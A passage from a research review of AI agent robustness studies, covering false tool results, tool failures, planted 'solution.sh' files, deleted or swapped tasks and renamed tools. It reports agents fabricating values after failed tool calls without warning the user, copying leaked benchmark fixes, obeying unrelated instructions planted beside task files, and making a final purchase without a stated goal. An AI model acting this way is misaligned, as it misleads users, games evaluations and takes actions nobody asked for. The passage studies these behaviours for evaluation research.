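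The low rates of ignored results don't show that models would trust their tools without being told to. The finance prompt, which Soni publishes as a representative example, calls tool results "ground truth" and instructs the agent to report them even when they contradict its memory.

Soni also did not measure what each model remembered. The "memorized" values are only ones that a model might plausibly remember. If a model does not remember the share price, the tool's result does not conflict with its recalled knowledge, and an answer that differs from the tool's may be invented rather than recalled.

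### Measuring what the model already knew

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did measure this. They asked 14 models each question three times without tools and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right at least twice. Then they gave the models false tool results. The table shows the average percentage of final answers that contained the false content.

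| Tool | All questions | Questions the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The second column is much better evidence that the tool result overrode the model's memory. The effect isn't limited to small models. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 no longer gave 33% to 40% of the answers they had recalled from memory.

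The search figures above are for plausible errors, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the models adopted it only 12.6% of the time. They also followed false results more often for facts that change quickly, which is sensible because a search engine should have more current information than a model. But some of the errors are hard to justify. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II when given the altered results.

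An agent can also notice an error and still repeat it. When Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode adopted a false code result, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of runs and the correct value in 73.0%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results contained a warning to the user.

### Values that no model can remember

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 questions that agents cannot answer from memory. The questions, published in September, are about records in fictional internal systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. No such account exists, so no training data can contain its balance. The agent has to call a tool, and every call returns the same unusable result. Any balance the agent gives must therefore be invented or copied from something in that result.

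The researchers sort the answers into honest reports of the failure, refusals that give a false reason, values with a warning, and values without one. They count false reasons and values without a warning as dishonest. The table covers the 688 questions that fall within the tool's stated purpose. The prompt told the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to base its answer on the tool's result.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers (%) |
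|---|---|
| A redacted value | 45.3 |
| A corrupted value | 23.3 |
| An outdated or expired record | 18.6 |
| A record without the needed field | 14.0 |
| An empty result | 8.1 |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| A server error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | 0.0 |

The server errors and timeouts came with an error status, but the other six failures came with the status "ok", so the model could detect them only from the content. Even an explicit error message doesn't help every agent. GiGPO-7B hardly reacted when ALFWorld returned a message that nothing had happened.

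The dishonest answers include invented values, such as a balance of $4,182.30, and tool output copied without thinking, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues count both as fabrication. The 45.3% for redacted values may therefore overstate the problem, since an answer that just repeats "[REDACTED]" would hardly mislead anyone.

Adding an instruction to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering lowered the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Apparently the model could usually detect a failure when it had to decide. But every tool call in this benchmark fails, so an agent that always declared failure would get a perfect score, and we can't tell whether the instruction also makes the model reject good results. The evidence is also dated, since all four models in the study are from 2025.

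### Recovering from a failure

An honest report is the best an agent can do when it has no other way to get the value. Often, though, it could retry the call or use another tool.

In *AgentRobustBench*, which first appeared in May 2026, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested 21 models, nearly all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 199 tool-calling tasks that they changed in 22 ways. Typos and rewordings lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points, and decoy tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points on average, and runtime errors by about 30.

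Only the runtime errors change what a tool returns. The agent's first call always produces an error, such as a timeout or a malformed reply, and the agent succeeds if its next call is correct. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.9% to 43.3% in this test. An agent that sent every call twice without reading the replies should score the same with or without the errors, so the drop suggests that the models reacted to the errors, but often badly.

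Zhou and colleagues looked at 808 such failures by one 3-billion-parameter model. In 47% of them, the model made no further call and often told the user to try again later. Stopping scores zero, although it may be the right response to an error such as a missing authorization. In nearly all the rest, the model made a wrong call. The researchers also trained a version of the model on altered tasks that did not include runtime errors. That version failed 702 times. It gave up less often, about 240 times instead of 380, but made more wrong calls, about 462 instead of 428.

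*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that each chain together several simulated tools. Each task has one normal version and four versions with a failure, which makes 2,000 in all. The failing tool returns either an error message or a false result in the usual format, either once or every time. The agent should retry after a temporary failure. Repeating the call doesn't fix a permanent failure, so the agent should then switch to another tool, or stop and report the problem if no other tool will do.

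The table shows how often nine models recovered, on average, when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Duration | Error message (%) | False result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4 | 27.7 |
| Permanent | 38.1 | 17.6 |

The false results, such as a negative price or a count of 10 next to an empty list, are supposed to be detectable by common sense. An agent can therefore have good reason to reject a result even if it doesn't know the true value.

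The warning made a big difference for some models. It raised the share of temporary false results that Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from from 8.1% to 55.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 5.1% to 30.0%. The standard prompt tells agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge, so the low figures may partly reflect agents following that instruction. But even with the warning, most models accepted most of the false results.

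### Responsive or gullible?

ToolFailBench and ToolMaze score the same behavior in opposite ways. An agent that always calls the right tool and repeats the result would do very well on the ToolFailBench traps, but in ToolMaze it would accept every false result. Such an agent is fully responsive, because a different observation leads to a different answer, but it never rejects a result that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that persistently misleading results can be worse for agents than no feedback at all.

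Rejecting a result is just as ambiguous. An agent that answers $180 when the tool returns a share price of $247.83 may have judged the result implausible, or it may have recited an old price without considering it. Here it should probably have trusted the tool, since share prices change and the model's memory is old. In other cases the agent can tell that the tool is wrong. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) describes an agent that asked a tool for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. The agent worked out that the answer should be 16, repeated the call and got 16.

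To tell good judgment from stubbornness, a test also needs to include correct results and count how often the agent rejects them. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. In web search, this lowered the adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it apparently also made the models somewhat more stubborn, since their accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls apparently made them a little more careful, since it lowered the adoption of false results to 70.0% and left accuracy with correct results at 94.2%.

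Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi directly measured how often models reject correct tool results, but on only 31 math problems. After one false result, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the researchers made them review their work before submitting, both models solved every problem. Each model rejected a correct result on one problem, which is encouraging, but one case in 31 is too few to estimate a rate. The models could also have solved many of these problems without the tool.

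### A second source to check

Agents often can't work out the true value, so a good test should give them another way to find it. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. In one example, the tool reports that Store A had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the table shows that figure for Store B. The amount is plausible, so the agent has to look at the rows to find the error. On 118 tasks, false results lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the scaffold.

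Tao and Yin distinguish agents that accept a false result without checking from those that check and accept it anyway. The distinction matters because a check can also return false data. When Tao and Yin allowed later results to be false too, they found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned false data, so the agent had little reason to reject the first result.

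An agent can also recover by luck. When only one result was false, running Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time raised success from 89% to 100%, even though the second run wasn't shown the first answer or told to check anything. The second run could read correct data, so the agent didn't need to suspect an error.

In a smaller experiment on 24 tasks from public datasets, an agent reviewed a transcript that already contained a false result, and the researchers controlled whether the later evidence was true. The agent corrected the answer in 47 of 48 runs when the new evidence was true, and in none of 48 when it was also false. If the agent had been reciting the datasets from memory, it should have given some correct answers despite the false evidence. This is strong evidence that the agent used what it read. But the researchers fixed the initial tool call, so the experiment doesn't show how often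 an agent would decide to check on its own.

A test could separate copying, reciting and checking more directly by making the second source disagree with both the tool and the model's memory. Suppose the model remembers a price of $180, the tool returns $247.83, and an official record that the agent can open shows $212. An agent that copies the tool will answer $247.83, one that recites will answer $180, and one that checks the record and trusts it will answer $212. The task would have to make clear that the record is more reliable than the tool, because otherwise an agent could check the record and still reasonably answer $247.83.

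## Planting the solution and deleting the task

An agent that calls a price tool expects a price and already has a use for it, but agents also see things they didn't ask for, such as an unfamiliar file in a directory listing. In an experiment published in April 2026, researchers placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. On AppWorld, it was available through an extra command among those for the apps, documented as returning the complete solution.

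The experiment tests what the researchers call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognize and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant.

### Seeing the solution and using it

The researchers used two measures modeled on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Discovery@k is the chance that the solution appears in what the agent sees in at least one of k runs. Interaction@k is the chance that the agent does something with the solution, such as opening the file or calling the command, in at least one of k runs. Both are averages over tasks.

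Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times, sees `solution.sh` in eight runs and opens it in three. Discovery@1 is 0.8 and interaction@1 is 0.3. The ten runs form 45 pairs, and in 21 of these the agent did not open the file in either run, so interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Interaction@10 is 1.

The table shows results for single runs, in percent. gpt-oss-120b is an open model from OpenAI, and GLM-4.7 is an open Chinese model.

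| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
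| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |

A third model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on terminal tasks, saw the solution in 79.7% of its Terminal-Bench runs and used it in 50.3%.

In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message the user's roommates and friends who had no Venmo account. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, including "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", then moved on to the help page for the phone app.

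On Terminal-Bench, the agents often missed the solution in one run and used it in another. Over ten runs, gpt-oss-120b used it at least once on 82.5% of the tasks. On AppWorld that figure was 5.3%, so more attempts hardly helped.

gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 17.4% of its SWE-bench runs, but its success rate rose by only one percentage point. If those runs were otherwise typical and had all succeeded, it would have risen by about nine points. In some of these runs, the agent may have opened the file without applying what was in it.

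### Effort, prompts, tools and training

More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11.1% of runs at low reasoning effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. Seeing the file more often explains part of the increase, but the agent also became more likely to use the solution when it saw the file, with the rate rising from 18% to 46%.

Prompting also increased how often the model used the solution, from 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt to 29.3% with an instruction to explore first and 37.1% with an instruction to investigate every discovered file before starting. The table reports 37.1% because the last prompt was the researchers' default on Terminal-Bench. In more than half of the runs where the solution appeared, the agent evidently didn't follow the instruction to investigate every file it discovered. This makes the Terminal-Bench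 result look worse for the agent, but it also means the result measures both instruction-following and curiosity.

Giving agents a file editor in addition to the shell lowered their use of the planted solution in all four comparisons on SWE-bench. For gpt-oss-120b in one scaffold, use fell from 16.0% to 8.4%, while the success rate on the unmodified benchmark rose from 5.8% to 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks, but this holds only for their prompts, not for the file editor.

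To study the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of tasks. The copy trained only on AppWorld used the planted solution at least once in ten runs on 26.9% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 41.5% for the copy trained on a broad range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld copy had a higher success rate on a single attempt (44.2% versus 34.5%) but a slightly lower one over ten attempts. It had apparently learned one good routine and tried fewer alternatives.

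Narrow training didn't always have this effect. On SWE-bench, the copy trained on software tasks used the solution more often than the broadly trained one (21.5% versus 14.8%), although the software copy was trained only once. The researchers also tried three ways of training the behavior directly, including removing files partway through a task and adding them back, but none increased the use of the solution.

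### Were the agents refusing to cheat?

An agent might notice a file called `solution.sh` but leave it alone because using it looks like cheating, or because the agent suspects a trap. A low interaction rate would then be a sign of good judgment.

The researchers used GLM-4.7 to review the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting of the solution, in runs where the agent never used it. The review found no case of suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 50.0% of these runs and mentioned it without planning to look in another 44.6%. In 4.9%, it stated a preference for its own approach, a category that would presumably include most cases of reluctance to cheat. On SWE-bench, both models left the solution unmentioned in over 96% of cases.

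An agent's written reasoning can omit why it made a choice, so varying the file name provides a second check. A cautious agent should be more willing to open `README.md` than `solution.sh`. But when the researchers put the solution in a file called `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same rate as before. On SWE-bench, even a file name with an instruction to read it first made no clear difference.

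Another of their arguments is weaker. When the task prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the solution file, it did so in 95.0% of runs, and its success rate rose to 81.7%. This shows that the model could use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission, so an agent that had left the file alone because using it seemed improper would also run it when told to. Asking the model, when the file first appeared, whether anything it had seen might be relevant is a better test because the question doesn't mention the solution. This raised use of the file from 37.1% to 53.3%.

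Together, these findings are good evidence that these models mostly overlooked the solution. But the models date from 2025, and some later ones do take ready-made answers. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured how much models gained from the fixes left in SWE-bench Pro's commit histories. Removing the fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points. Two smaller Qwen models gained 17% and 21% from the leaked fixes when prompted to inspect the project's history. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded the public project, found the fix and copied the files.

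These agents either searched for the answer or found it in a place where programmers normally look, but opening a stray `solution.sh` is not part of a programmer's usual routine. Newer models may also have learned that copying an answer is wrong, so a low interaction rate from them would be hard to interpret without reading their reasoning.

### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

The second experiment removes the task and keeps the observations. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from the middle of runs in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" and kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. The prompt let the agent ask the user a question instead of acting. Each model responded ten times to each situation.

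The first three columns of numbers show how often the models acted anyway, in percent. Most of the remaining responses asked for the task.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | ALFWorld, next step suggested | ALFWorld, choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 98.3 | 58.3 |
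| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 96.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

The last two columns divide the ALFWorld situations by whether the agent's earlier actions make the next step obvious. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe should obviously open the safe, while one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to take it. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted 99.7% of the time in the first kind of situation and 28.9% in the second. Qwen3-8B acted at nearly the same rate in both.

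Liu and colleagues adjusted the ALFWorld groups by hand after exploring the data. They finalized the WebShop groups before generating any responses, and the contrast for GPT-5.6-Sol was much smaller in those groups. The model acted 100% of the time when the agent had already selected all the product's options, and 89.2% of the time when one option was still open.

Many responses acknowledged that the task was missing. In one WebShop run, the agent had just selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal wasn't stated, reasoned that grey must have been a requirement because it had clicked on that colour, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, and a judge model found that all 920 depended on details DeepSeek didn't have. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely acknowledged that anything was missing, but it may still have noticed, since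 it returned only about 100 characters of reasoning per response.

### When carrying on is reasonable

An agent that acts without a stated goal may be inferring one, since the history came from a run with a real task and contains clues about what that task was. Someone standing in front of a safe with a phone in their hand can make a decent guess at the task, and opening the safe does no harm. Buying the curtains is harder to defend, because the purchase is final and the agent could easily have asked first.

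Liu and colleagues also ran complete episodes in which the task was vague or contradictory. The agent could again ask questions, and a relevant question got it the full original task. The agent asked nothing in 82.2% of the 2,250 episodes.

Whether this mattered depended on what was missing. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", which is clear enough, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, one task was to put something in the red box if it melted above 150°C and in the green box otherwise. The altered version said "the box" in both cases. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes that it solved with the full task but failed with the altered one. These failures are much stronger evidence of a problem than the 82.2%, which includes many cases where the agent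 had no need to ask.

### Swapping the task

Deleting the task shows what an agent does without a goal. To test whether an agent follows the goal it is given, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with one that made the recorded action wrong. In WebShop, for example, the new request might specify a different color. They checked that the new task was still achievable from the same situation, then measured how often the agent chose the recorded action anyway.

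They did this for seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning them on demonstrations from each environment. The seven models did not include GPT-5.6-Sol. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the seven, in percent.

| Environment | Before fine-tuning | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.6–6.0 | 2.1–14.0 | 14.3–55.0 |
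| ScienceWorld | 0.0–2.2 | 1.0–8.6 | 6.6–33.1 |
| WebShop | 0.1–10.0 | 1.9–10.3 | 7.7–22.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the models rarely repeated the old action. Qwen3-8B repeated it 0.6% of the time in ALFWorld, even though it acted in 98.5% of cases when the task was "xxxx". So a model can keep acting without a task and still change its actions when it has one. The table for deleted tasks therefore can't show that GPT-5.6-Sol would ignore a task it was given.

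Fine-tuning increased the rate for every model in every environment, except one model in WebShop, where it dropped slightly. Some of the increase may reflect better formatting, because responses without a readable action counted as not repeating the old one. Formatting is a harder way to explain the continued rise after 20 updates, since models usually learn a format quickly.

Even so, six of the seven fine-tuned models chose the old action less than half the time in ALFWorld, though they didn't necessarily choose a good one instead. When Qwen3-8B was trained on all three environments together, it repeated the old ALFWorld action only 7.2% of the time but chose the new action the researchers had verified only 13.3% of the time. Other actions could also have been right, so its rate of good choices is unknown.

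Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before every action, but its rate of old actions still rose during training. In one response, the model wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then moved the first one to a drawer.

### What fine-tuning does to attention

When a language model produces a word, it gives each earlier part of the text a numerical weight, called attention, that controls how much information it takes from that part. Throughout training, Liu and colleagues measured the average attention to the task and to the current observation, using the same 500 examples for each environment. Overall, attention to the task fell and attention to the observation rose. In a typical case, attention to the task fell in 84% of the model's layers.

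Attention is only a rough guide to what affects a model's decision, because the model can copy information about the task into other parts of the text and read it from there. The swapped tasks are better evidence because they measure behavior.

Liu and colleagues suggest that both changes come from the demonstrations. If an agent in a demonstration has just picked up a phone and reached an open safe, the next action is usually to put the phone in the safe. A model can predict that action from the situation alone, so training does little to teach it to check the task.

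The proposed remedy, TPNLL, trains the model to attend to the task. It also shows the model the demonstrated response next to a similar but different task, and penalizes the model unless the response becomes less likely there. For Qwen3-8B, success on unfamiliar types of task rose from 54.9% to 59.4% in ALFWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3% in ScienceWorld and from 47.3% to 51.0% in WebShop. Using randomly chosen tasks instead of similar ones gave almost no benefit, perhaps because the response was already unlikely next to an unrelated task. These modest gains suggest that neglecting the task somewhat lowers fine-tuned agents' success rates.

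### One habit or two?

The results of the two experiments seem at first to conflict. Agents in the first kept pursuing the task and ignored an observation that would have solved it, while agents in the second followed the observations and managed without the task.

Both results could come from a habit of doing whatever usually comes next in similar situations. After listing AppWorld's commands, an agent with a message to send usually opens the help page for the phone app. Training examples hardly ever contain a command that gives away the answer, so the agent has no usual response to one. After carrying a phone to a safe, an agent usually opens the safe, whatever its task is. The habit would also explain why GPT-5.6-Sol stopped to ask more often in ALFWorld when the next step wasn't obvious.

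A third experiment fits this account quite well. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and put it in a file or command output that the agent would probably read. They placed a distractor, an instruction unrelated to the task, next to this cue. In one example, the agent had to recover missing database records. The cue identified the corrupted file and gave the expected number of records, while the distractor was an instruction to save the computer's kernel version to a file.

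Ten models, all newer than gpt-oss-120b, usually used the cue. On tasks they could solve with full instructions, they succeeded in 57% to 85% of the runs in which they saw the cue. But many also followed the distractor.

| Model | Succeeded after seeing the cue (%) | Left the distractor alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 12 |

These agents clearly don't ignore all unexpected text. They seem more likely to act on it when it looks like part of the job. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't act on the distractor 88% of the time when it was unrelated to the work, 68% when it matched the surrounding files and 50% when it resembled the task itself. Removing the cue also made models less likely to obey the distractor. An instruction in a working file suggests a next step, but a file called `solution.sh` does so only if the agent considers what might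 be in it.

Claude Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to explain as a habit of doing what usually comes next. In the database example, it used the cue but rejected the distractor because the user hadn't asked for it. So at least one model was checking instructions against its goal.

Three papers also give more specific explanations for ignored observations. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which ALFWorld agents neglected a new observation. The agents had no strong expectation before acting, formed a confident but wrong one as soon as they acted, and kept it after seeing the result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often copy from the text in front of them. After a tool call failed, the same call became the most likely next action on a large share of the test items, although it hadn't been the most likely on any of them before. *From Inertia to Objectivity*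 (2026) describes a bias toward the agent's own earlier actions and tests it by varying only whether the model appears to have made the previous search itself.

Copying a call that has just failed and sticking to a belief formed a moment ago are not familiar sequences from training. A broader tendency to continue the text so far might explain both, but it could also explain almost any other mistake.

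The habit of following familiar sequences is probably part of the explanation, but this hasn't been properly tested. The two main experiments had no models in common, and their training results only partly agree. Fine-tuning made agents less responsive to a swapped task in nearly every case, but narrow training reduced the use of planted solutions on AppWorld and not on SWE-bench. Running both tests on one model at several points during fine-tuning would help. If a single habit is responsible, the model should use planted solutions less as it becomes more likely to repeat the old action after a swap.

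## Renaming tools and changing them without notice

If agents tend to do whatever usually comes next, they should struggle when a familiar command has a new name or works differently. Researchers test this by changing the tools while keeping the tasks the same. An agent that reads the current tool descriptions and results can adapt, but one that repeats old commands from memory will fail.

### New names for the same actions

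Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, introduced PIPE, a test that renames an agent's actions but keeps their descriptions and effects the same. In one version, the new names are synonyms, so in WebShop `search` becomes `query` and `click` becomes `select`. In the other, they are meaningless symbols such as `z1` and `z2`. The prompt explains what each new name does, and the old names return an error. The measure is

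score gap = score with the original names − score with the new names

The table shows WebShop scores, which give partial credit for products that nearly match the request. The AgentLM models are versions of Llama 2 that other researchers fine-tuned on records of agent runs that used the original names. Agent-FLAN was trained on similar data.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
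| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

AgentLM-14b has the best score with the original names and a gap of about 57 points. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the new names, so renaming doesn't seem to make shopping harder in general. But GPT-5-mini, which had no fine-tuning on these runs, handled synonyms and failed almost completely with symbols. Results in other environments were less consistent. On database questions, AgentLM-70b fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms, while AgentLM-7b rose from 24 to 31.7.

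GPT-3.5 is a different model from Llama 2, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues made a better comparison by testing four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models before and after fine-tuning them. In ScienceWorld, the new names lowered these models' scores by an average of 4 to 7 points before fine-tuning and 21 to 31 points after it. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. The model evidently learned something about the game, but much of its improvement depended on the wording of the commands.

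Fine-tuning can even make an agent perform worse when tools are renamed. With symbols in place of the tool names, Gemma 3 12B solved 27% of ALFWorld tasks before fine-tuning and 13% after. But fine-tuning on recorded runs doesn't always make an agent depend on the original names. It raised Qwen3-14B's WebShop score from 9.6 to 88.9, and the model still scored 84.0 with synonyms and 81.8 with symbols.

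### Repeating an old name after a correction

In one WebShop run, the `click` action had been renamed `press`. The agent tried to click on an option, and the environment returned an error with an instruction to use `press` instead. The agent then tried to click on another option, so it clearly failed to use the feedback.

After fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B used old names about 13 times per ScienceWorld task. Before fine-tuning, it almost never did.

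Counting calls that use old names matters because a score can fall for other reasons. In a second version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 21.9 to about 7 even though the model almost never used an old name. In *ALIAS* (2026), a test of writing formal software specifications, renaming lowered a Qwen model's success rate by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen, so memory of those tasks can't explain the drop.

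### Offering both names at once

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. They listed each action under its original name and a synonym, then repeated the test with the order reversed. Interface Reliance (IR) is

IR = exp[(1/K) Σₖ log((nₖ,old + α) / (nₖ,new + α))]

Here K is the number of tasks, and nₖ,old and nₖ,new are the number of times the agent used the old and new names in task k. The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 3 means the agent used the old names about three times as often as the new ones in a typical task.

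Suppose an agent uses an old name 20 times in one task and a new name once in another. With α = 1, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which mostly reflects the length of the first task. IR takes the square root of their product instead, which gives about 3.2.

In ALFWorld, AgentLM-14b had an IR of 15.5, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. This version of ALFWorld renamed only the labels for the agent's thoughts and actions, so that "ACTION" became "MOVE". The result therefore shows a strong preference for a familiar output format, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent understood commands such as opening a cabinet.

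AgentLM-14b's IR in WebShop was 1.00, which suggests no preference, although its score had collapsed when only the new names worked. An agent could also get an IR of 1 by using only old names in half the tasks and only new names in the rest, or by making no valid calls at all. IR therefore can't replace the score gap or a count of rejected calls.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents rely less on familiar names when there are few tools to learn. This fits some of their results, but WebShop, which has only two actions, produced the largest gaps. The amount and variety of training may matter more. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on database tasks, its score with new names fell at first, then recovered with further training. In ScienceWorld, the gap remained through all eight passes over the data.

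Another way to test whether an agent relies on tool names is to keep a familiar name and change what it means. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) includes tasks in which a tool's description forbids its old use and a different tool does the job. An agent that chooses tools by name alone will pick the wrong one.

### Working out what unnamed tools do

PIPE still gives agents a description of each action. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes the descriptions as well. Its 28 tools do jobs like reading files and checking network connections, but have names such as `fn_efc8`. Parameters and result fields also have meaningless names, and random words stand for success and failure. If an agent calls a tool with the wrong parameters, the error message gives the right parameter names and types, but not what the parameters are for.

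Each episode has five tasks, and an agent completes it only by solving all five. It gets up to 100 actions per task and can use what it learned in earlier ones. The researchers then added three difficulties, first separately and then together:

- **Reassignment:** between tasks, 7 of the 28 tools exchange names.
- **Random failures:** 15% of valid calls return a timeout.
- **Time limits:** some tasks must be finished within ten actions of a particular call.

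The table shows the percentage of 20 episodes that each model completed, and the average for all 15 models.

| Condition | All models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal names | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scrambled | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Scrambled, reassignment | 23 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Scrambled, random failures | 26 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 5 |
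| Scrambled, time limits | 19 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 5 |
| Scrambled, all three | 3 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The averages mostly reflect weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with scrambled tools, even when the names changed between tasks, so it must have learned from the results of its calls. With all three difficulties, it completed no episodes but still solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks.

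GPT-5.4 ended all its failed episodes before running out of actions, so its low scores may reflect a tendency to stop early as well as difficulty in learning the tools. Effort also affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. With reassigned names, it completed 10% of episodes at its lowest reasoning setting and 90% at its highest.

### Following a chain of moved tools

An agent that has already learned the tools doesn't have to start again when some of them exchange names. Toh and colleagues describe a shortcut called cycle tracing. Suppose that tool A reads files, B lists users and C tests a network connection. After the change, B reads files, C lists users and A tests the connection. An agent that wants to read a file can proceed as follows:

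1. It calls A and gets the result of a connection test. It remembers that C used to do this, so something else must now be at C.
2. It calls C and gets a list of users. It remembers that B used to do this.
3. It calls B and reads the file.

This takes two extra calls. With only three tools, guessing would take slightly fewer, 1.5 on average. In the benchmark, though, the chain contains 7 of the 28 tools, so tracing takes six extra calls, compared with about 14 for a random search. A task that needs four tools has a 71% chance of needing at least one that moved, so tracing adds an expected 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, calls per task.

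In the four tasks after the first, reassignment added about 19 actions per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Claude Sonnet 5, more than four times as many as tracing would have needed. Toh and colleagues give higher ratios, 5.6 and 7.5, but these include exploration that the agents also did when no names changed. Some extra exploration was unavoidable because tracing requires a complete map, and the agents had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the tools by the end of the first task.

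Still, the agents rarely followed the chain. After finding a moved tool, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choices. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% by chance. The agents usually learned that a name had changed, but not where the missing tool was likely to be. Success rate alone doesn't show this difference, since Sonnet's was perfect.

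Some agents didn't even learn the first part. Qwen 3.6 27B had used `fn_fc40` to search for files, and after a change the tool returned something else. The agent concluded that its search terms were wrong and kept calling the same tool with new ones.

### A change after the first use

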